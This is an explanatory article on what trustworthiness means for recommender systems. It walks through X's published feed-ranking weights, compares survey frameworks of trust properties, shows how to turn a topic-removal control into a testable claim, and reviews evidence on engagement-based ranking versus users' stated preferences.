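# Trustworthy recommender systems: what trust means for ranking algorithms and how it is tested

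## How a recommender ranks items and who depends on it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order. The items can be posts, videos, products, songs or news articles. The first recommender, Tapestry, dates from 1992, and most large online services now use them. *Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a McKinsey estimate that recommendations drive 35% of purchases on Amazon and 75% of viewing on Netflix. Until the early 2010s, researchers judged these systems almost entirely by accuracy, meaning whether people clicked on or bought what the system picked. Trustworthiness covers accuracy and all the other properties that give people good reason to rely on a system.

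Much of the debate about trust concerns engagement, meaning users' recorded clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement-based ranking orders items mainly by how likely the user is to act on them. The simplest alternative on a social network is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs only a list of those accounts and the time of each post. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that the most frequent posters dominate such a feed and that users have trouble finding interesting people they do not already follow.

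### One feed request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example because it published working settings for its "For You" feed in August 2026. This default feed mixes posts from accounts users follow with posts from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated walk-through of the published code, follows a single request from the moment a user opens the app.

The system begins by gathering candidates. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It represents the user and each post as lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, and retrieves the posts that seem most likely to interest that user. These two components and some smaller sources produce a few thousand candidates. Other platforms typically narrow potentially millions of items to only about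 500 at this stage, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The system cannot recommend a post it misses here, however well that post would have scored.

A recommender represents each user with numbers that combine long-term information about the user with a history of recent actions. Computing these numbers is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits.

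The ranking model then makes about sixty separate predictions for each candidate post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author or report the post. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model scores each candidate without regard to the others, so a score stays valid when the surrounding posts change. X therefore stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time may get much the same feed.

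The system then combines the predictions into one number. For a user *u* and an item *i*, the scoring formula is:

score(u, i) = w₁ × p₁(u, i) + w₂ × p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × pₙ(u, i)

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and each *w* is the weight the company has given that action. For viewing time, the prediction is a number of seconds instead of a probability. Unwelcome actions such as reports have negative weights.

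Take two invented posts and two actions. Post A is an angry political post, with a reply probability of 0.10 and a like probability of 0.05. Post B is a useful explainer, with a reply probability of 0.02 and a like probability of 0.20. Twitter's weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, which gives:

- Post A: 13.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.375
- Post B: 13.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.37

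The angry post scores nearly four times as high, although the user is four times as likely to like the explainer. If a reply weighed less than 1.875 times as much as a like, the same predictions would rank the explainer first. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides what counts as a good post, and would still have to decide this if the model's predictions were more accurate.

Each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as reporting a post. The formula does not use the number of reports or likes the post has already collected. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes this point to correct a claim, which spread after X published a weight of −234 for a report, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports also need a large weight because they are very rare, and their tiny predicted probabilities would otherwise barely affect the score. X's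 engineers explain in a code comment that the weights reflect how often an action happens as well as how much the company values it.

The recommender then adjusts the summed scores for variety and other aims. X multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It also lowers the scores of successive posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a floor of 25%. Another adjustment penalises posts that closely resemble one another.

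The system then checks the fifty remaining posts against a separate set of visibility rules, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Posts from authors the user does not follow face 26 additional checks. X selects fifty posts so that it can drop some at this stage and still fill a feed of 35. It adds advertisements last, and may reorder the posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

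### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Its pipeline already had the same outline. According to NBC New York's summary of the company's blog post, it fetched the best tweets from several sources, ranked them with a machine-learning model, then filtered out tweets such as those from blocked accounts or those the user had already seen. The model predicted 15 kinds of engagement for each tweet, according to the explanatory page *Engagement Weight Calculator*.

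Twitter published the weights in a documentation file and soon changed them. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described a version in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author was worth 75 retweets. They also noted that key parameters, the model's learned values and the data were missing. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the replacement values, including the 13.5 and 0.5 used above.

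The next major release came on January 20, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk had promised it ten days earlier and had said X would repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. By then X had switched to a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, for its predictions. In the accompanying description, which HackerNoon reproduces, X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. X did not publish the weights, PiunikaWeb (2026) noted, so an outsider could see that X added up predicted actions but could not repeat the calculation for posts A and B. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann and other experts judged the release not very meaningful, because an AI model does most of the selecting and nobody outside X knows what data it is based on.

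X filled part of the gap on August 13, 2026, when it added the working weights and the code that filters posts for visibility. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), called this release much more substantial than the earlier ones. On the same occasion, Social Media Today reported, X announced a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. The new weights change the score of the two example posts, though not their order:

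| | Twitter, earlier 2023 file | Twitter, revised 2023 file | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Score of post A | 2.725 | 1.375 | 0.525 |
| Score of post B | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The comparison is rough because the models behind the predictions also changed and the 2026 formula has many more terms, some of which can matter more than the reply weight. Copying a link now has a weight of 20, so B would overtake A if the predicted chance of the user copying its link were about 1.6 percentage points higher than for A. B would also overtake A if A's predicted chance of being reported were only 0.14 points higher than B's, or if A were its author's fourth post in the batch and so fell under the rule on repeated authors. Clicking through to a profile had a weight of 12 in the revised 2023 file but now adds nothing.

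People at X still decide a lot by hand. They chose the sixty-odd weights and the multipliers that follow, and they can change them at any time. The engineers' statement about hand-engineered features refers only to what goes into the model.

Published code is also informative only to the extent that it matches the running system. Musk seemed to accept this in July 2026, when he promised to open X's whole code base after a security review and to invite third parties to check that match, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source") reported. The system also keeps changing. By October, Musk was describing new models that would better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end. X had not explained when these would arrive or how much they would count relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again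 To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

### How the system learns from its own choices

The model bases its predictions on the platform's logs of what users did after a feed showed them a post. From millions of these records, it learns which users tend to act on which posts. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on the 2023 release argues that the data matters far more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If that is right, even a complete release of the code leaves out most of what determines a feed.

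The model learns revealed preferences this way, meaning what a person's actions suggest they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a survey, a setting or a written request. The two can differ. For example, if someone replies to post A in irritation, the log records the reply but not the irritation, and the person might well say in a survey that they would rather have seen post B.

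The logs are also biased towards the system's own earlier choices, because it can record a user's responses only to posts that it chose to show. Suppose a new user is equally interested in politics and gardening, and the feed starts with twenty posts on each. By chance, the user replies to two political posts and no gardening posts. The model raises its estimate for politics, and the next forty posts include 35 on politics and five on gardening. The user now has only five chances to show an interest in gardening, down from twenty. In this feedback loop, the ranking shapes behaviour, the behaviour becomes data, and the data shape the next ranking. On X, the loop can begin before any scoring, because recent actions also influence which candidates Phoenix retrieves.

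Engineers can weaken the loop by showing some posts that the model has little evidence about. X's code does this on a small scale. For each request, it can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. This gives unknown authors a chance to be seen, but it affects only one of the 35 places in the feed.

People who write posts also learn how the system ranks them. Two days after the August release, a marketing agency advised its readers to write posts that people will forward and, above all, to avoid being muted (Foreground Digital, *X published the real rules of reach*, 2026). Advice like this changes what people post, and therefore the pool from which the system gathers its next candidates.

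### Who depends on the ranking

Users depend on the feed to show them what they came for, and a malfunction can prevent that. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts people did not follow, MediaPost (2026) reported. A recommender can also harm users when it works as designed. Wang and colleagues give the example of addictive games, which closely match young children's preferences but can harm their lives and schoolwork.

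Suppliers are the people and organisations whose items compete for a place in the ranking, such as authors, sellers, musicians and news publishers. They need exposure, which is the share of users' attention that an item or supplier receives from its place in the ranking. An over-sensitive spam filter can take that exposure away. X tunes some of its filters to catch as much spam as possible in posts from strangers, which causes more false alarms, so an innocent post may reach only its author's followers. The interests of suppliers and users also conflict here. Dropping the 0.75 multiplier would help authors whom nobody follows yet, but it would put more posts from strangers into everyone's feed.

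The platform itself relies on its ranking to keep users and advertisers. Groups of paid or automated accounts can deceive it by faking interactions with an item so that the model learns to promote that item. The platform then shows users what somebody else wants promoted, and its records become less reliable evidence of what people want.

The public includes people who never open the app. Wang and colleagues observe that fake news may suit the tastes of the minority who read it while misleading many others and causing serious social problems. X's scoring formula doesn't measure such effects, because every term in it concerns something the viewer might do. Protection for everyone else has to come mostly from the visibility rules and filters. One of these, which X wrote to deal with Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations for the country's 2026 elections.

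## Turning trustworthiness into claims that can be tested

How much people trust a ranking can differ from how much trust it deserves. Suppose a feed has a button marked "remove this topic", which displays a thank-you message but doesn't change the ranking. Many users will press it and feel that they have some control. This raises perceived trust, meaning how far users say or show that they rely on the system, without making the system more trustworthy. If an engineer makes the button work after most users have noticed that it did nothing and given up on it, the feed becomes more trustworthy, but those users have no reason to trust it more.

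Real users also judge recommenders by things that have little to do with the ranking. In interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), users mostly based their trust on the platform's size and service infrastructure, and one suspected "secret deals" between the system and a shopkeeper. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) describes an experiment in which only some of the adolescents using an e-learning platform could steer which exercises it recommended. Those with control liked having it, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in trust or anything else they measured. Participants in both groups mentioned the platform's "professional" design as a reason to trust it. A developer could not have used the trust scores to identify which version gave users control, although the result doesn't prove that control has no effect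 on trust.

Behaviour can mislead in the same way, because a platform that counts only accepted recommendations can record over-reliance as success. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, treats it as a sign of over-reliance when buyers accept many recommendations and then rate the homes as poor matches after touring them.

### When trust is well placed

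The standard account of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. How much they trust depends partly on their general readiness to trust others and partly on three beliefs about the other party:

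- **Ability:** it has the skills for the task in question.
- **Benevolence:** it wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
- **Integrity:** it keeps to principles that they find acceptable.

Each of the three can be high while another is low. Mayer and colleagues describe an able, honest manager who has no particular attachment to an employee and might use the employee's admission of a mistake to help the company at the employee's expense. Similarly, a feed's model may predict replies very accurately, and the company may publish its weights and stick to them, while those weights favour posts that users would rather not have seen. Predictability isn't enough either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, being predictable doesn't give them a reason to bring it.

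Mayer and colleagues defined trust only for parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, so their model needs some care when applied to software. A ranking algorithm has no intentions, so the question of benevolence is about the company and what it chose the weights to achieve. The three factors are also beliefs. They help explain why someone trusts a feed, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

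The philosopher Onora O'Neill considers finding that out the main task. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a 2013 talk, O'Neill argued that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, and that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles. Opinion polls cannot reveal either mistake, because they record only attitudes.

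O'Neill also points out that the sensible reply to "Do you trust teachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone might reasonably trust a feed to find funny videos but not to choose their medical news. People therefore need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability at the specific task, and it has to be simple enough for them to use.

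Researchers call the match between trust and trustworthiness calibration. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, expresses the mismatch as a number:

Δ = H − M

Here *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The designer chooses a threshold τ. The person trusts the system too much if Δ is above τ and too little if Δ is below −τ. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.2. The fake topic button might give *H* = 0.8 and *M* = 0.3, so Δ = 0.5, which is too much trust. The repaired button might give *H* = 0.3 and *M* = 0.8, so Δ = −0.5, which is too little. Too much trust can lead people to misuse a system and too little can lead them to abandon it, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

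The subtraction makes sense only if *H* and *M* are on the same scale and there is a sound way to estimate *M*. There is no accepted single number for a recommender's trustworthiness. Researchers have instead broken trustworthiness down into properties.

### What the surveys include and leave out

Three surveys from 2022 and 2023 set out the properties most researchers now work with. All three include robustness (the system keeps working despite attacks and bad data), fairness, explainability and privacy, but the other properties they list differ.

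*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds controllability, meaning that users can influence what the system recommends. Control can be explicit, as when someone edits a list of interests, or implicit, as when they click "dislike" and the system works out what to change. The survey covers five properties and says there are others. It often defends a property by its effect on perceived trust, arguing, for example, that users who feel unfairly treated will eventually lose trust. This argument fails when a system discriminates without anyone noticing, although the survey also objects to discrimination itself.

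Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, leave out controllability and add two dimensions. The first, auditability and accountability, means that outsiders can inspect the system and it is clear who is responsible for what. The second, environmental well-being, covers the energy and hardware a model uses. Zhao and colleagues cite a training run on data from the shopping site Taobao that took 621 minutes on four graphics chips, at an average of 56.39 watts. If that figure is for each chip, the run used about 2.3 kilowatt-hours. This is very little electricity, so environmental well-being matters mainly for much larger models or ones that a company retrains often.

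The 2023 overview by Wang and colleagues has the widest scope. It adds responsibility, reliable evaluation and people's own perception of trustworthiness, and it calls for all the aspects to work together. It also covers the users, items and providers around the system, since a sound algorithm can still give bad recommendations if sellers list fake products or paid accounts post fake reviews. But it defines trustworthy users as those with true and accurate profiles, so someone who gives a false birth date to protect their privacy would count as untrustworthy. Wang and colleagues also write that whether a recommender is trustworthy "ultimately depends on human's feeling and perception". By that standard, the fake topic button would make a feed more trustworthy until people discovered it was fake.

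The newest of these surveys, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), covers recommenders built on large language models. It reviews over 200 studies and identifies six dimensions. Five are the same as those of Ge and colleagues, and the sixth is factuality. An ordinary recommender picks from a catalogue, but a language model that writes out its recommendations can invent a film. Engineers can prevent this by allowing the model to produce only valid item names, or by matching whatever it writes to the most similar real item. Testers can measure the share of recommendations that match nothing in the catalogue. This share is little help in judging whether the model's description of a real item is right or up to date.

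Language models also change what the older properties involve. A user can type a request instead of moving a slider, but a request is less precise than a setting such as "diversity = 0.8", because a small change of wording may produce a different list. To test fairness, researchers can change the gender stated in a prompt and compare the two lists. Wang, Cui and colleagues note that a difference might be unfair treatment or legitimate personalisation, and that the comparison alone is not enough to tell which. They also define controllability more broadly, to include the platform's ability to steer the system towards its own goals, so a recommender could do well on controllability even if its users have no control.

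The table leaves out the four properties that all the surveys share.

| | Ge and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (2023) | Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User control | Yes | No | No | Yes, along with platform control |
| Auditability and accountability | No | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental well-being | No | Yes | No | No |
| Factuality | No | No | No | Yes |
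| Users' perception | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trustworthy users, items and providers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whether the objective serves the user | No | No | Partly, under responsibility | In the definition only |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Wang, Cui and colleagues define a trustworthy recommender as one whose objectives and behaviour align with human values, but none of their six dimensions tests the objectives. Wang and colleagues come closest with their responsibility aspect, which requires recommendations to benefit all stakeholders, but they give no measure for it and no rule for cases where one stakeholder gains at another's expense. Ge and colleagues describe success as a balance between users' need for control and the platform's revenue and engagement goals, but don't say where the balance should lie.

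The feed described earlier ranked an angry political post above a useful explainer because a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like. Engineers could make that feed resist fake accounts, protect personal data, and be equally accurate for men and women. They could add a truthful explanation ("you often reply to posts like this") and a working mute button. The feed would then do well on all five of Ge and colleagues' properties and still put the angry post first. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the surveys cover ability and integrity at length but benevolence hardly at all.

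### Conflicts between properties

Another objection to these lists is that they don't rank the properties by importance. This is a bigger problem because some of the properties conflict, so a company can't improve them all at once.

Fairness can conflict with privacy. To check whether it recommends low-paid jobs to women more often than to equally qualified men, a job site needs to know users' gender, the kind of information privacy rules are supposed to protect. Ge and colleagues point out that some users withhold such details because they fear unfair treatment, which makes unfair treatment harder to detect. One solution is federated learning, in which each user's device does part of the training and the sensitive data never leave it. But a personal device with a weak password may be easier to break into than a professionally guarded server, so federated learning can make the system less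 robust.

Explainability can conflict with robustness. The most useful explanations are often counterfactual, meaning they tell people what would have changed the result. A seller who learns that a product would have ranked higher with twenty more five-star reviews could buy twenty fake ones. Companies can respond by making explanations vaguer, but that also makes them less useful to honest users. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where safeguards against attack can leave a model's reasoning hidden and its answers too cautious.

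Ge and colleagues conclude that improving each property separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. That seems right, and it means a company could score well on four separate tests and still make the system worse overall.

Researchers usually reply that priorities depend on the use. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) contrasts what an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation needs from an AI system with what a curious student needs. For financial recommendations, Zhao and colleagues stress accuracy under attack, protection of customers' data and fair treatment in loan approval. All of these could reasonably matter less for an app that suggests songs. Wang, Cui and colleagues add that some requirements should be strict limits, particularly where a breach could cause serious harm. A company would then look for the most useful ranking that keeps the risk of leaking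 personal data below a fixed level, and would not exceed that level to gain accuracy.

This reply is convincing for a system with one narrow purpose, such as recommending loans. It is weaker for a social media feed, where the same ranking handles jokes, election news, health advice and posts from friends, often within a minute. By default, the platform also decides what the use requires, so it helps to state priorities in a form that other people can see and dispute.

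### From a property to a claim

"Our feed is controllable" is too vague to be wrong. To turn it into a claim that could fail a test, a company or its critics need to answer five questions:

1. Whom does the claim protect?
2. What will testers measure?
3. What will they compare it with?
4. What result counts as failure?
5. Who can check?

Take the claim that users can remove a topic from their feed, and suppose that the topic is betting.

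The claim protects people who have asked not to see betting posts, some of whom may be recovering from a gambling addiction. It does not protect people who write about betting, whose posts will be shown less often if the control works. Stating this at the start makes clear that, in this conflict, the user's wish outranks the writer's interest in being seen.

The obvious measure is the share of posts in the feed that are about betting, but testers have to decide which posts qualify. A betting company's advertisement should count, because users who want to avoid betting will hardly care whether somebody paid for the post. A football clip that shows a bookmaker's logo on a shirt is harder to classify, so the testers need a written rule. The people who apply the rule should not know which feeds had the topic removed.

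Testers also need to measure control over a long enough period. Wang, Cui and colleagues criticise existing measures for checking only single responses, not whether the system keeps following an instruction over a long series of exchanges. A feed could drop betting posts for an evening and bring them back the next week, after the user lingers on one post about a match, so a thirty-day test would be more serious. An empty feed would pass even that test, so testers should also measure how much unrelated material disappears, such as ordinary football news.

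For the comparison, a user's feed from the previous month is a poor choice, because betting posts may multiply before a big tournament whatever the user does. A better method uses pairs of sock-puppet accounts, which are accounts run by a script that imitates a user so that testers can record how the system responds. Both accounts in a pair follow the same people and view the same kinds of posts, but only one removes betting. The effect of the control is then:

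reduction = 1 − (betting share with the topic removed ÷ betting share without removal)

If betting makes up 2% of one feed and 8% of the other, the reduction is 75%. The comparison also detects a button that does nothing. With such a button, an account that rarely sees betting posts would still meet almost any limit on them, but its twin would see just as few, so the measured reduction would be about zero.

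After a 75% reduction that leaves betting posts at 2%, about half of all 35-post feeds would still contain at least one, so betting posts would be reduced but not removed. The threshold should match the wording on the button and the harm a mistake could do. *CRiDiT* likewise advises stricter thresholds where the risk is higher. For someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, one post in 200 might be acceptable, which would put a spoiler in about one feed in six. For betting, one in 1,000 seems more reasonable, which would affect about one feed in 29.

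Testers need more evidence to support a stricter threshold. If they see no betting posts in a sample of *n* posts, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Supporting a limit of one in 200 would take a sample of about 600 posts with no betting posts among them, and a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. These figures are minimums because posts in the same feed are not independent. Testers should therefore spread the sample over many accounts. They should also fix the threshold before they collect the data, or the company will be tempted to choose one that it has already met.

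The last question is who can check the claim. The platform can examine the feeds of everyone who used the control, but it has an interest in the answer. Outside researchers can run paired accounts, although scripts may not behave much like people. Individual users can spot a betting post that slipped through but can't tell what else the filter removed, so they need a published result that they can understand. O'Neill points out that medical consent forms are often so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. A forty-page technical report on topic controls could have the same problem. Most users could act on a sentence such as "Of every 1,000 posts shown to people who removed betting, four were about betting," and they would learn from it that the control had failed.

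The full claim might read: "When an adult removes betting from the main feed, at most one in 1,000 of the posts and advertisements they see over the next 30 days is about betting. They see at least 90% as much other football content as a matching account that removed nothing. Outside researchers can repeat the test." This is specific enough for people to dispute its terms, for example by arguing that 30 days is too short or that the limit is too loose.

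The same questions can help test a property that the surveys neglect, which is whether the ranking's objective serves the user. Testers could ask people which posts were worth their time, and the engagement-based ranking would fail if it did worse than a reverse-chronological feed. Choosing what to measure is difficult because people's answers may not match their clicks.

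## Choosing what the ranking optimises: engagement or what users say they value

A ranking algorithm has to optimise something that a computer can estimate for every item. Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, points out that this goal is too broad to decide which post a particular user should see next. Predicted clicks, replies and viewing times are specific enough. Users produce the data for these predictions simply by using the app, and an engineer who changes a weight can see the effect on clicks within days.

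### Why companies keep choosing engagement

Engagement-based ranking also brings people back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform, and keep using it for longer, than users with chronological feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public figures on this. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In similar tests in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

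These tests compared chronological feeds with each company's complete ranking, which also included quality scores and other terms, so the results can't be attributed entirely to engagement predictions. A bigger problem is that time spent and return visits are themselves measures of behaviour, and don't show whether users were glad they came back. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to what Facebook's rules forbid, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

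### How more use can bring less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who always refills the bowl is treating behaviour as preference, which would probably be right for salad but is less reliable for crisps.

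Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be the user's real ones. Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

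- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, and the user gains *v* − *W* per item for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

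session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and that the items have no pull on the impulsive self, so *p* = 0. The user views ten items and gains 5. The company then tries two different changes:

| | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
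|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Items that stay interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Items that are harder to stop viewing | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

Visits get longer by half in both cases, so the company can't tell from their length whether it has helped the user. If it makes the items even slightly more moreish than in the last row, the user expects to be worse off for visiting and quits, so visit length drops from 15 to zero without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

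If value increases with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the benefit at first rises with engagement, reaching 6 when visits average 11 items. It then falls to zero at about 18.6 items, which is again the point of highest engagement. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit up to an average of 11 items and a bad one beyond that.

The company in this model wants to help its users but sees only what they do, so a charity that re-ranked the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. The model assumes that people can judge whether their visits are worthwhile on average, which may be optimistic. It is also debatable whether the reflective self is always right, since an hour of silly videos isn't necessarily a loss just because the viewer disapproves of it the next morning. The model shows only that engagement can mislead, and researchers have to ask users to find out how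 often it does.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. People could take part once in each of four rounds, which produced 1,730 usable responses. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based ranking. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. On average, the two lists had 2.35 tweets in common.

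Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

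The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In the table, anger runs from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and preference from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The last column gives each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much the averages varied between people.

| | Newest first | Twitter's ranking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
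| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made participants feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. Among political tweets alone, the anger that authors expressed rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Participants reported that the ranked tweets made them happier, as the researchers had expected, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected those three emotions to decrease.

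Engagement-based ranking did better on user preference than on anger. Participants liked the tweets it picked slightly more overall than the newest tweets, which they would have seen without any ranking, and liked them less only for politics. When asked whether they wanted the political tweets that Twitter picked, "yes" answers still outnumbered "no" answers by about 47 percentage points, compared with 52 points for the newest political tweets.

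Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They put the tweets each participant said they wanted first, then those the participant was indifferent to, then the unwanted ones. They broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. It was also more one-sided, with fewer tweets from political opponents. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

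This drawback may be avoidable. With only three possible answers, many tweets tie, so the rule for breaking ties matters a lot. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and participants did not see more from their own side. The pool of tweets was also small, and about half of it came from the engagement-based ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. A platform could choose from far more posts. However, the re-ranking was not part of the registered plan, and about 77% of participants leaned left, so the test needs repeating with a more typical group.

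In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match the values those people said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Replies may explain part of this gap between what people want and what the ranking shows them.

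People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replying to a post to argue with it may therefore lead the system to show that person more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. X has since reduced the weight it gives to replies, so the effect may now be smaller.

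### Predicting what people would say

KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), by an expert group at Georgetown University, argues that platforms don't have to choose between engagement-based ranking and a chronological feed, and that they should rank by long-term value to users. One way to estimate this value is to ask people about individual posts. No company can ask about every post, so it asks a random sample of users about a few posts and trains a model on the answers. The model then predicts how any user would answer about any candidate post, and the scoring formula can include this prediction alongside others.

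Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already using such surveys, but a KGI commentary describes the practice as "far from pervasive". Both could be true, since companies that attend a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably more interested in such alternatives than most. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such predictions are often weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

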